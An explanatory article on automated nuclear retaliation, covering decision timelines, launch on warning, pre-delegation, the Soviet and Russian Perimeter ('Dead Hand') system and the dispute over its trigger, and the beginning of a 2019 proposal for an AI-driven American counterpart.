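# Automated nuclear retaliation: from the Soviet Perimeter system to AI in nuclear command and control

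## Why would a state let a machine retaliate for it?

In automated nuclear retaliation, a machine does some or all of the work of ordering a nuclear strike after an enemy attack. At the extreme, a computer would launch the missiles by itself. Milder forms are routine. Satellites and radars detect missile launches, and computers process the data for officers to judge. The best-known system designed for retaliation is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union built as a backup in case its leaders were killed. Russia inherited it. In 2019 and 2024, American writers proposed a U.S. counterpart, arguing that new weapons leave a president too little time to respond. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

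### Second strike and decapitation

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat that an attacker will suffer unbearable damage in return. The threat works only if the victim can still carry it out with the forces that survive the attack. Strategists call this retaliation a second strike. A state that can count on one leaves its enemy little hope of winning a war by surprise, which is why the larger nuclear powers spread their weapons among hardened silos, aircraft and submarines.

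To retaliate, a state needs more than surviving weapons. Somebody with authority has to decide, and the order has to reach the crews. The people, sensors, computers and links that do this work are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons* that in the United States only the president may order the use of any of the nearly four thousand weapons in the stockpile, and that no adviser has to consent.

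That concentration guards against a rogue general, but it also gives an enemy a small target. In a decapitation strike, a few warheads on the right buildings might kill the leaders or cut their links to the forces, leaving an intact arsenal with nobody entitled to use it. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, names an attack on the national leadership as the most worrisome threat to decision time. It adds that in a large attack, a president who fears losing contact with the forces may feel pressed to launch before that happens.

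### From detection to launch order

According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles launched from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines close to its coast perhaps half that. If the president wants to retaliate before the warheads land, everything from the first detection to the last order has to happen within that time.

Knight-Boyle describes the American warning sequence. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once, and ground stations pass the data to the warning centre in Colorado, to Strategic Command in Omaha and to the Pentagon's command centre. Officers there judge how confident they are that an attack is under way. If they are highly confident, the president may hear of it within minutes of the launch. Ground radars can detect intercontinental missiles about ten minutes into their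 flight. American practice is to compare the radar data with the satellite data, because the two kinds of sensor work on different physical principles and the comparison is meant to ensure that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack.

Meanwhile the president joins a conference with whichever advisers the military can reach. A military aide carries the "football", a briefcase with prepared strike options and communications equipment. The president can pick an option, ask for another, or do nothing. To order a strike, the president reads out a code from a card. The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock the weapons. The Pentagon's command centre then turns the decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and can send it within a minute. Crews check the message against sealed codes. Land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the order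 arrives, and submarine missiles could launch after about 15 minutes, and nobody can recall them once launched.

Published estimates of the time left to decide differ mostly in what they count. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, starts with a 30-minute missile flight and subtracts only the launch procedures, which it puts at two minutes for silos and twelve for submarines. That leaves 28 or 18 minutes for everything else, including detection and assessment. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts estimate the president's own share at less than ten minutes. A missile from a nearby submarine would arrive in about 15 minutes, so even the Nuclear Threat Initiative's method leaves only 13 minutes for every step before a silo launch. The slower submarine procedure is less of a constraint, because a hidden submarine can fire later as long as the order gets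 out in time.

Hypersonic gliders have made these figures contentious. An ordinary rocket launches the glider, which dives back into the upper atmosphere and manoeuvres as it glides to its target. The Washington Times (2023) reported testimony to a House subcommittee that such weapons could cut a long-range attack from 30 minutes to 15. An intercontinental missile covers about 10,000 kilometres in 30 minutes. To cover that distance in 15, a glider would have to average about 11 kilometres a second, but *Quantification of Hypersonic Missile Capabilities using the Hypersonic Glide Vehicle Simulator* (Tracy, Wright and colleagues, 2026) gives the top speed of a modern intercontinental missile as about 7.5. A glider on the same rocket loses 10 to 20 per cent of its speed as it levels out, and drag slows it from then on. *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2021)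 uses a model in which a glider that starts at 6 kilometres a second loses about half its speed over 6,000 kilometres and arrives later than a ballistic missile on a comparable rocket.

Gliders do shorten the warning from ground radar, because they fly low and the curve of the Earth hides them for longer. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Hypersonic Weapons Primer* (2019) cites a RAND calculation that, for weapons with a range of 3,000 kilometres, a ground radar would detect a ballistic warhead about 12 minutes before impact and a glider about 6. Sources disagree on whether satellites can make up the difference. The Union of Concerned Scientists calculated that existing satellites could follow a hot glider through most of its flight, but *Hypersonic Weapons* (Sayler, 2024) cites American defence officials who call the present sensors insufficient. One of them says such targets are 10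 to 20 times dimmer than those the satellites normally track. This disagreement is mainly about tracking the glide. The rocket that lifts a glider burns like any other, so satellites should detect the launch as early as they do now. But the radar warning comes late, and the target is harder to predict, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on these weapons. A president might therefore know that missiles were coming but not learn until shortly before impact whether they were aimed at Washington.

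### What a state that fears decapitation can do

One answer is to launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report incoming missiles but before any warhead has exploded. During the Cold War the American Joint Chiefs of Staff called this "launch under attack", according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that obtains and publishes secret government records. Radars gave the United States a basic ability to do this in the early 1960s, with 15 minutes of warning, and satellites improved on it in the following decade. Launch on warning is attractive because the missiles leave before the enemy can destroy them and the president is still alive to give the order.

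Objections to launch on warning are nearly as old as the idea. While the warning radars were still being built, analysts on a National Security Council planning board pointed out that a commander can recall a bomber but not a missile. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, reportedly told a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he held the post, even if it then needed 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived. In 1979 William Odom, a White House military aide, argued that the warning systems were not good enough and that the strike would in any case hit empty Soviet silos. American policy settled on ambiguity. A directive from President Reagan ruled out irrevocable reliance on launch on warning, but also called for leaving Soviet planners unsure whether it would happen. Moscow could not adopt launch on warning at first because its sensors were too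 poor, but Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied both sides, argued that it later became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy.

A state can also remove the need for haste. If enough of its weapons would survive an attack, its leaders can wait to see whether the alarm was real. Chambers and colleagues judge the American force highly survivable already and recommend protecting it and its command links further. They also advise keeping the option of a prompt launch, because an enemy who knew the option was gone would have less to fear. The United States applies the same logic to its command posts. Knight-Boyle describes two kinds of aircraft that can take over if the fixed centres are destroyed, one of which can itself launch land-based missiles. Survivability does most to relieve the pressure to act quickly, but it protects submarines better than the people who command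 them, and a crew that survives an attack still needs somebody alive to send its orders.

Pre-delegation deals with that gap by authorising subordinates in advance to launch under stated conditions. President Eisenhower began it in 1956, when he allowed air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they had no time or no means to reach the president. He worried about how much latitude he was giving them. In 1961 Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that an officer who faced a large Russian military move and could not reach the president might start "the thermonuclear holocaust" on his own.

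The standing orders of the period, codenamed "Furtherance", went beyond giving commanders discretion. Until 1968 they called for an "automatic" full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if China had no part in the attack. President Johnson revised the orders after his advisers unanimously urged him to. Later administrations withdrew commanders' remaining authority step by step. The last formal grant, to the head of North American air defence, seems to have ended in 1992, and it was 1997 before the Pentagon finished fitting submarine missiles with devices that stop a crew from launching on its own. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually came to see that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications also made it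 easier to withdraw this authority, and a state without them would find it harder.

Britain relies on sealed orders. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, where the letter is kept in a safe inside another safe. The captain is to open it if a nuclear attack has destroyed Britain and those in authority are dead. They include a second person designated by the prime minister, according to The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews*. Forces News lists the four instructions that outsiders believe possible: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or go under American or Australian command if you can. The list is unofficial, and Pashby's *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* reports that the Ministry of Defence, asked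 under the Freedom of Information Act, held no information on the options. An enemy cannot know which instruction the captain will find, so the letters deter through the mere possibility of retaliation. They also let a prime minister decide without time pressure, but without knowing the circumstances of the actual war.

Backup transmitters instead protect the link that carries the order. From the 1960s until 1991, the United States maintained the Emergency Rocket Communications System, a small set of rockets that carried radio transmitters in place of warheads. A crew would record the launch order in the transmitter and fire the rocket, which would broadcast the order in flight to forces within line of sight. The system could only relay an order that someone with authority had already given.

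A planner who follows this reasoning to its end is left with automation. Survivable forces and backup transmitters both require a living decision-maker. Launch on warning requires one who can be persuaded within minutes, and pre-delegation requires trust in officers who may be frightened, cut off or wrong. A machine can check on its own whether an attack has happened and whether the leadership has gone silent, and respond accordingly. Automation might also make a hasty launch less likely, since a leader who believes that retaliation will follow his death has less reason to launch on a doubtful alarm. These advantages depend on the machine recognising an attack correctly, and the danger of error is greater than with launch on warning to the extent that fewer people can stop a mistaken launch.

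### A ladder of automation

"Automated" can describe anything from a radar to a computer that fires missiles, and much of the argument about such systems comes from people using the word differently. It helps to rank systems by how much of the decision the machine takes over.

| Rung | What the machine does | What people still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warns | Detects launches or explosions and reports them | Assess the report, decide, order and launch | American warning satellites and radars |
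| 2. Advises | Filters warning data, assesses the threat or ranks the options (decision support) | Decide, order and launch | Software to brief a president in a crisis |
| 3. Passes authority to a crew | Checks set conditions and, if they hold, releases launch authority (semi-automatic retaliation) | Switch the system on beforehand; the crew makes the last decision | Perimeter, in accounts that include a human crew |
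| 4. Launches | Checks the conditions and orders the launch itself (automated launch) | Switch the system on beforehand | Perimeter, in accounts that leave the crew out; Kahn's "doomsday machine" |

Launch on warning belongs on the first rung because a person still has to choose, however hurriedly. The briefing tools that Chambers and colleagues recommend belong at the bottom of the second, since they would mainly present information to the president more clearly. The step to the third rung is the hardest politically, because authority then passes to a crew without any leader transferring it at that moment. The step to the fourth matters most for accidents, because on the lower three rungs no missile launches if everyone does nothing after the alarm.

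Survivable forces, pre-delegation and the British letters are not on the ladder, because no machine makes any part of the judgement. The same is true of the Emergency Rocket Communications System, despite its hardware. But retaliation can be automatic without a machine. The Furtherance orders were "automatic" and involved no computer, yet an officer who followed them exactly would have attacked China as surely as a program would.

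Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described a fully automatic "doomsday machine" in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). This hypothetical computer would set off a stockpile of hydrogen bombs and poison the planet with fallout if it detected a nuclear attack. The threat would be hard to doubt, since no human could lose his nerve and stop the machine. Kahn did not want the United States to build one, and it never existed. The film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) made the idea famous, and journalists have since used the phrase for Perimeter, although that system is a means of ordering the launch of ordinary missiles at an enemy.

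## How does the Soviet Perimeter system work, and does it need a human?

Perimeter is meant to send a launch order to the missiles after the people authorized to give one are dead or out of reach. According to the best-supported account, it needs humans for two steps. Leaders have to switch it on in a crisis, and a crew in a bunker has to send the launch order once sensors detect nuclear explosions and communication links to the high command have failed. But the former Soviet officials who discussed the system in the 1990s contradicted one another, and one general said that nobody would need to push a button.

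### From activation to launch

The most detailed public description of Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who helped develop it and later wrote a book on nuclear command. According to the account he gave Nicholas Thompson of *Wired* in 2009, the system is largely dormant in peacetime, and a high official has to switch it on.

Pavel Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes Perimeter's activation as part of the wider Soviet launch procedure. In normal times the command equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order. After a warning of attack, the duty officer at the General Staff's command centre sets up a conference call, which probably has to include the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command" from their nuclear suitcases. This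 command opens the channels that could carry a launch order and authorises at least one reserve command post to issue that order by itself under set conditions, but it does not launch anything. Podvig thinks a Soviet leader, unlike an American president, almost certainly could not order a launch alone.

Once the system is on, it checks a network of sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on the country's territory. Yarynich listed seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors, and other accounts add light sensors. The designers presumably wanted several kinds so that the system would not mistake an earthquake, which produces no flash or radiation, for a nuclear explosion.

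If the sensors indicate an explosion, the system checks whether any links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and no further signs of attack appear for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, since officials who could order a counterattack are presumably still alive. If the links are dead, the system immediately transfers launch authority to whoever is on duty in the bunker. This bypasses every layer of normal command, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted in *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), its summary of Thompson's article.

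David Hoffman, an American journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the late Cold War arms race, said in an interview published by Daily Kos (2009) that the crew was three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep under a small town outside Moscow. They had a checklist to confirm that the switch was on, that all communication with the Kremlin and the commanders had stopped, and that there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three conditions were met, the officers had the power to launch.

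They would launch a handful of command rockets, which broadcast launch codes as they fly over the country, like the rockets of the American Emergency Rocket Communications System. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the branch that operates Russia's land-based missiles, said that the command rockets' silos could withstand 240 kilograms per square centimetre of pressure, compared with a little over 100 for ordinary missile silos. His interview is in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon.

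Every account describes the last step as automatic. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) explains that the command rockets send the launch order directly to the missile silos, and in later versions also to mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers. Silo missiles that have survived the attack then launch without their own crews carrying out the launch procedures, so the officers in the bunker are the last human check on those missiles.

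Officers lower in the chain have caught a mistake from above before. Podvig retells an episode from Yarynich's book in which the Rocket Forces' command centre sent out a preliminary command by mistake. One missile division followed the procedures and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. A preliminary command is far short of a launch order, so the episode was not a near miss in the usual sense. But the command rockets are meant to bypass the kind of officers who caught the error.

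### From Signal to Perimeter

In the 1960s, Soviet missile units would have received a launch order over the ordinary military communications network. In 1967 the Soviet Union began work on a dedicated system called Signal, through which headquarters could send missile units any of 30 prepared orders. Signal was not fully automatic, and it would have been useless if headquarters had been destroyed.

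That weakness became more serious when Soviet strategy changed. In the second half of the 1960s, rival missile design bureaus fought over what kind of war their missiles should be built for, a dispute insiders called the "small civil war". A high-level commission settled it by recommending that the country ride out an attack and then retaliate. According to Podvig, this required missiles in hardened silos and a command system that could still deliver orders under nuclear attack. The designers also worried about an unauthorised launch, and set a target of making one about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

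Andrian Danilevich, who served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990, told Hines and colleagues in an interview that the military first worked on preventing unauthorized launches, and then had to work out how to guarantee that the weapons would be launched. Its solution was to send commands automatically over many channels, by telephone and radio, and finally by missile.

Development of Perimeter began in 1974. The Yuzhnoye design bureau adapted an existing intercontinental missile to carry a transmitter section weighing about 1.4 tonnes. The rocket made seven test flights between 1979 and 1986, six successful and one partly successful, and the system entered service in January 1985. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) describes a trial on 13 November 1984. A rocket took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia and transmitted a launch order to an R-36M, the heaviest Soviet missile, which left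 its silo in Kazakhstan about forty minutes after the rocket's takeoff. Western satellites monitored the launch, but nobody saw anything unusual in it.

By then Soviet officials were acutely afraid of a decapitation strike. Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on defence industry, recalled that his department treated the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night. When the United States deployed Pershing II missiles in Europe, he and his colleagues concluded that the only possible target was the leadership in Moscow, because the missiles could not reach most Soviet silos.

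### The dispute over the trigger

Most of what outsiders know about the trigger comes from interviews that John Hines conducted in Moscow between 1989 and the mid-1990s for BDM, an American defence contractor. BDM delivered the study to the Pentagon in 1995, and the National Security Archive made the interviews public in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). Four of his interviewees are important here: Korobushin, Kataev, Danilevich and Viktor Surikov, who was deputy director of the main Soviet missile research institute from 1976 to 1992.

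The four agreed on more than later retellings suggest. All described command rockets, and none described a machine that stood ready to fire in peacetime. When Hines asked Korobushin whether an earthquake might set the system off, he replied, "The system is not on," and said it was for use only in a crisis. Their accounts differ on what would happen after someone switched it on.

Korobushin gave the most alarming account, in December 1992. He said the Soviet Union had a system "in place" that would automatically launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders and command centres were gone. A combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger the command rockets. Kataev's account was similar. According to *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010), a summary of his interview, leaders first had to unblock a mechanism that prevented firing. After that, numerous sensors for flash, seismic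 shock, radiation and atmospheric density controlled the rockets. Kataev said the system was definitely operational by the early 1980s.

Surikov told Hines in September 1993 that he and his staff had designed such a trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors that would launch the rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. The director of his institute and the Central Committee secretary responsible for military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it. Surikov said Akhromeev did so on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had told Hines nine months earlier that the system was in place. Hines and colleagues recorded that the trigger "was never realized".

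Danilevich also said that the General Staff had rejected an automatic trigger because it could cause an accidental nuclear war. He said it was no longer necessary either, because early warning had improved and missiles were ready in seconds, which left time to gather a group of decision-makers.

Of the four, Surikov and Danilevich are the better witnesses on this point. Surikov would have known whether anyone built his design, and engineers rarely make up stories about their work being rejected. From 1984, Danilevich was special assistant to Akhromeev, whose decision it was. Danilevich was also recorded on audio tape, which Hines and colleagues considered the best kind of record, whereas the accounts of Korobushin's and Surikov's interviews rest on notes. Korobushin was also in a position to know, since he had been responsible for the Rocket Forces' control systems, while Kataev was further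 from operations.

Korobushin and Kataev are also not independent witnesses. The interviewers tried to question people apart from their colleagues so that they would not influence one another, but Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office and Kataev took part in it. Kataev's date of the early 1980s is also a problem, because the command rocket was still in flight tests then. Surikov's chronology fits better. Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, so if he rejected the trigger in that post, as Hines inferred, he may have done so only months before Perimeter entered service without it.

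Danilevich's testimony is also unclear in places, which may explain some of the confusion. Earlier in the same interview, he said that once seismic activity had shown that a hit was massive, a missile flew and gave a signal for the "automatic use" of the remaining weapons. He thought the Americans had the same thing. Hines objected that in the American system somebody had to push a button to launch the rocket, and Danilevich agreed, saying that the missile was launched and the signal then went out automatically. Part of his crucial sentence about the trigger itself is inaudible on the tape. He clearly described only the transmission of the order as automatic, but a listener could easily think he meant the decision as well. Korobushin may have confused the two in the same way, or he may have wanted an American visitor to believe in the system, and the interviews don't settle which.

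Inconsistent use of the name "Dead Hand" has added to the confusion. Hines and the men he interviewed used it for the automatic launch system. Hoffman uses it for a fully automatic design that Soviet planners drew up and abandoned as too risky, and reserves "Perimeter" for the version with officers in the bunker. Podvig treats "Dead Hand" as a loose label for the whole Soviet approach to retaliation.

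The system became publicly known outside the Soviet Union in 1993, when Bruce Blair described it to *The New York Times*. In his account, officials would activate it by sending a coded message to bunkers south of Moscow. If sensors then detected a nuclear attack on the capital and the links to the top commanders broke, underground antennas would send low-frequency signals to the command rockets. The Independent reported that other specialists thought his theory unlikely but by no means impossible. They were too sceptical about the system's existence, but their doubts about how automated it was may have been justified. By 2007 Blair was describing its purpose as "semi-automatic retaliation to a decapitating strike".

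The best evidence against a fully automatic Perimeter is a Soviet document from the 1980s, which Podvig has used in several works. In it, the author proposes an automatic mode that would be switched on during a "threatening period", with the adversary told that it was on, and complains that the idea was getting too little attention. He had no reason to pretend that the system wasn't already automatic, since he was lobbying for that change, and he was writing at the time, whereas the interviews came years later. Podvig concludes that the Soviet system never operated in automatic mode.

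Perimeter belongs on the third rung of the ladder in the previous section, semi-automatic retaliation, at least as the Soviet Union ran it. The evidence for this, one document and the memories of a few well-placed men, is good but not overwhelming. The evidence is weaker on whether the equipment could have run without a crew. Surikov said that nobody built his trigger, while Podvig writes that the capability for automatic operation existed in the 1980s. Both can be right if engineers gave the reserve command post an automatic setting that did not use Surikov's design, but no public source confirms this.

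It is also uncertain how much the crew adds. Hoffman says the officers would have to decide whether to launch, which suggests real discretion, but Podvig says the extent of their autonomy is unknown. In 2026 he asked whether it makes much difference if an operator deep in a mountain turns a key on seeing a red light, or if the signal that turns on the light goes directly to the key's circuitry. If the officers have orders to launch whenever three conditions hold, and no outside source to consult, they can add little to the sensor readings. They can still hesitate, refuse, or notice something the designers did not foresee, which is valuable but much less than the word "decision" implies.

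### Did Perimeter let leaders wait?

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely, both by deterring an American attack and by giving leaders an alternative to launching on a doubtful alarm. A leader who fears being killed before he can respond can switch the system on and wait. Nothing happens if the alarm is false and no warheads arrive, but retaliation follows a real attack even if he is dead.

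Soviet leaders might have wanted a way to avoid making the launch decision themselves. According to the National Security Archive, Leonid Brezhnev trembled when he was asked to push a button during a 1972 command exercise, and wanted to be told that it was definitely an exercise. Hoffman writes that Perimeter let a leader who did not know whether missiles were coming leave the decision to somebody else.

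Whether Perimeter restrained Soviet leaders depends on what they would have done without it, and the evidence on that is divided. According to Podvig's history, the Soviet Union had planned since the early 1970s, more than a decade before Perimeter entered service, to wait for confirmation of an attack. After the preliminary command, the General Staff would hold back until it had that confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then, the leaders could decide not to respond, and they might have treated a single detonation as an accident.

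The Soviet Union could wait before retaliating because it did not need many of its weapons to survive. One document that Podvig cites assumes that about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Danilevich said that a tenth of the original arsenal was thought to be enough. The plan's weak point was the launch order, which Perimeter protected. If Podvig is right, Soviet leaders already had the option of waiting, and Perimeter made it safer.

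Korobushin remembered the plan differently. He told Hines that the control system's main objective was to launch as soon as sensors detected enemy launches, and he believed the Rocket Forces had achieved this. Satellites would give warning about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm the missiles' paths about 14 minutes before impact. The leaders could then take more than 10 minutes to decide. The order would reach every launch site in 13 seconds, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. These steps add up to between 11 and 12 minutes, so on his figures the missiles would have left two or three minutes before impact. If this was the real plan, Perimeter was a backup in case it failed, and a Soviet leader facing a doubtful alarm would have been under nearly as much pressure as before Perimeter existed.

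Surikov, more pessimistic still, told Hines that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first in a crisis, because the people who really understood the missiles and their communications did not believe they could ride out an attack and respond effectively. Danilevich flatly denied that the General Staff had ever seriously considered a first strike, but acknowledged that plans for one existed on paper. Yarynich's argument works only if leaders trust Perimeter, and if Surikov's colleagues were as doubtful as he said, they would not have found the system very reassuring.

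Podvig gives a geographical explanation. The Soviet Union had no radars close to the United States, so it would have detected incoming missiles late, and its satellites could confirm an attack but did little to lengthen the time for a decision. Launching on warning alone was technically possible but extremely risky. He writes that in the early 1980s Soviet planners moved towards launching while an attack was in progress, but still meant to wait for the first explosions. This might explain part of Korobushin's testimony, since firing between the first and last enemy warheads also requires missiles that are ready within a minute. It does not explain his claim that the aim was to launch on detection. Podvig relies partly on Yarynich's book for the rule about waiting for explosions, so his history is not a fully independent check on Yarynich. The distinction between launching on detection and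 waiting for a strike was also never very clear. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2001), a chapter in a book that Podvig edited, says that the Soviet Union would decide to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear strike, but also that officials determine whether an attack has begun from the detection of missile launches.

The command rockets could also have made a hasty launch easier. Kataev said that they had two triggers, the Dead Hand and central control. The second was for situations in which warning systems had detected an attack and there was no time for normal launch procedures. A leader could therefore rely on Perimeter to guarantee retaliation while waiting, or use the same rockets to save minutes when firing at once.

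Switching Perimeter on also changes the risks of waiting. Podvig notes that the threshold for a preliminary command is not prohibitively high, because it is not a launch order. Yet once leaders have sent it, a reserve post may launch without them if its conditions appear to hold. A RAND report on accidental nuclear war lists a false indication of attack by the Dead Hand system as one of three paths to such a war, alongside a false alarm in early warning and the escalation of a conventional conflict near Russia. A leader who activates the system is less likely to launch on a false alarm himself, but he raises the risk that somebody else will launch after a nuclear accident or sensor fault that coincides with a communications failure. That is probably a good exchange, since the second kind of error requires several things to go wrong together. But they are not fully independent, because communications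 are most likely to be under attack in the same crisis that would lead leaders to switch the system on.

Yarynich was right that Perimeter gives a leader a reason to wait, but there is no evidence that any leader has waited because of it, and no known alarm has tested the argument. The best-known Soviet false alarm, which Stanislav Petrov judged to be false in September 1983, came more than a year before Perimeter entered service. Russia has not given up launch on warning since then. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way to attack it, and a 2024 revision extended this to massive launches of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that such language may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain.

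### Perimeter today

Russian officers have publicly confirmed that the system survived the Soviet Union. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter existed and was on duty.

Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, discussed Perimeter in 2018, after the United States had announced that it would leave the treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles. In some reports he said that Perimeter was working and had even been improved, and in others that it might become ineffective. Both can be true, because Perimeter can only launch missiles that have survived, and new American missiles in Europe could destroy more of them before the order went out. Yesin had reason to think about such weapons, since he told Flashback Television, for *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse*, that in 1983 he had taken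 charge of medium-range missiles in the operations department at Rocket Forces headquarters. His worry in 2018 seems to have been about the missiles that would be left, not about decay in the command system.

The system next made headlines in late July 2025, during an argument on social media. President Trump was pressing Russia to end its war in Ukraine, and Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and deputy chairman of the country's Security Council, answered that each new ultimatum was a step towards war. Trump told him to watch his words. On 31 July Medvedev replied that Trump should remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. On 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's remarks were more than talk. He did not say where the submarines were going, or whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered.

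Neither message contained any information about Perimeter. Medvedev was taunting Trump and had no authority to activate the system. The order may have changed little at sea, since American missile submarines are always on patrol and can threaten Russia from far away. Still, Trump had responded to a mention of the Dead Hand by publicly giving an order to nuclear forces.

Much better evidence about the system appeared in September 2026. *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), by the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch, is based on a joint investigation with *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group. Danwatch had collected more than two million Russian military procurement documents from a public database. They included thousands of orders, starting in 2018, for "Object 1335", a command bunker inside the mountain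 Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. By 2024 the military had bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers, enough cement for a building of 30 to 40 storeys and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. It had also ordered drilling equipment, mine ventilation and protective gear against chemical and radioactive materials.

In *Russia Has Modernised the "Perimeter" Nuclear Retaliation System*, a report for the Russian government's newspaper, Esina (2026) reported explanations from two foreign experts. Jeffrey Lewis, an American nuclear weapons specialist, said that the bunker housed Perimeter's control system and that Russia was worried about growing American capabilities. A Norwegian lecturer in intelligence cited the bunker-busting bombs that the United States had used in Iran, and thought the Russians were protecting the site against every kind of attack.

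The construction is well documented, but the word "reactivated" is wrong. Danwatch wrote that analysts had long believed the bunker to be dormant. Podvig replied that Russia could not reactivate something it had never switched off. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) put his view in its headline. Part of his evidence is a Dossier Center photograph of a poster with the history of the military unit that runs the site. Planners first proposed a command post with "absolute" protection between 1975 and 1980. Engineers then found that the mountain's rock lets radio signals through unusually well, and construction began in 1982. In his view, this chronology leaves no doubt that the bunker has been operating for a long time. He also objects to treating the bunker as the home of the whole system, because it is one of several reserve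 command posts, some of them in aircraft, and Perimeter is one of several ways to send the order.

Podvig does not see the upgrade as a sign of paranoia, because any nuclear power needs a command system that can survive an attack. This does not really contradict Lewis, since the upgrade can be normal for a nuclear power and also a response to improved American weapons.

Victor Khalin, a retired major-general who took part in upgrading the bunker after 2005, wrote that Perimeter can now work in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In Russian technical usage, an automated system leaves a part to a human operator and an automatic one does not. If Khalin meant the terms in this sense, the equipment at Kosvinsky Kamen can send the launch order without its crew. Podvig regards this as an old capability and doubts that it makes much difference at a reserve command post, where the operator would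 only be confirming that the conditions had been met. He worries more about the earlier steps, in which people assess the warning data and decide whether to send the preliminary command, because computers already do much of that work and a hurried official may simply accept the result.

Khalin did not say which mode Russia uses. The evidence that a crew makes the final decision dates from the Soviet period, and Podvig sees no sign that the upgrade changed the basic principles. But if the automatic mode exists, the crew's role depends on Russian orders and practice, which the leadership could change in a crisis without building anything new.

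## What did American advocates of a "Dead Hand" propose?

Soviet planners built Perimeter because they feared that an American strike would kill their leaders before anyone could order retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States increasingly faced a similar danger. They suggested an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved beforehand and order the launch. Both men worked in nuclear education for the Air Force, Adam Lowther as a teacher of courses on deterrence and nuclear command and Curtis McGiffin as an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology. They had good reason to worry about the American command system, but most of the weapons they listed shorten warning time less than they claimed, and their system would have depended on the same sensors the president relies on.

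### The time-compression argument

Lowther and McGiffin divided retaliation into three steps, which they called detect, decide and direct. The United States must finish all three while someone can still give an order and the forces can still receive it. Missiles had already cut the available time from hours to minutes, and American officials adapted with satellites and better radar. According to Lowther and McGiffin, the newest Russian and Chinese weapons could cut it so far that the present system would be too slow, even after modernisation. They called this loss of time "attack-time compression".

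Lowther and McGiffin cited several weapons as evidence. They quoted Rich Moore, a RAND engineer, who said a defender might have six minutes between the launch and impact of a hypersonic cruise missile, which is powered all the way to its target. Glide vehicles fly at close to Mach 20, and their destination can remain unclear until the last seconds. Stealthy cruise missiles are mostly slower, but they fly low and take roundabout routes, so radar may miss them. A Russian company also markets a launcher that looks like a standard shipping container and could be carried on a cargo ship, a train or a truck.

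The most worrying use they described for cruise missiles was an opening strike on the command system. A few undetected missiles could destroy the centres and links a president would use to respond to the main attack. This version of the argument holds even if the new weapons are no faster than the old ones, as long as they arrive undetected.

### Three options and a fourth

Before turning to AI, Lowther and McGiffin considered three other options. One was to build a second-strike force robust enough for the United States to absorb a surprise attack before deciding how to respond. They granted that this might deter an enemy who hoped to gain by striking first. But it would mean accepting many American deaths, perhaps the loss of the leadership, and damage to the arsenal and its command links. It would also disrupt a modernisation plan expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. New land-based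 missiles, for instance, might have to move around by road and rail instead of sitting in the old silos.

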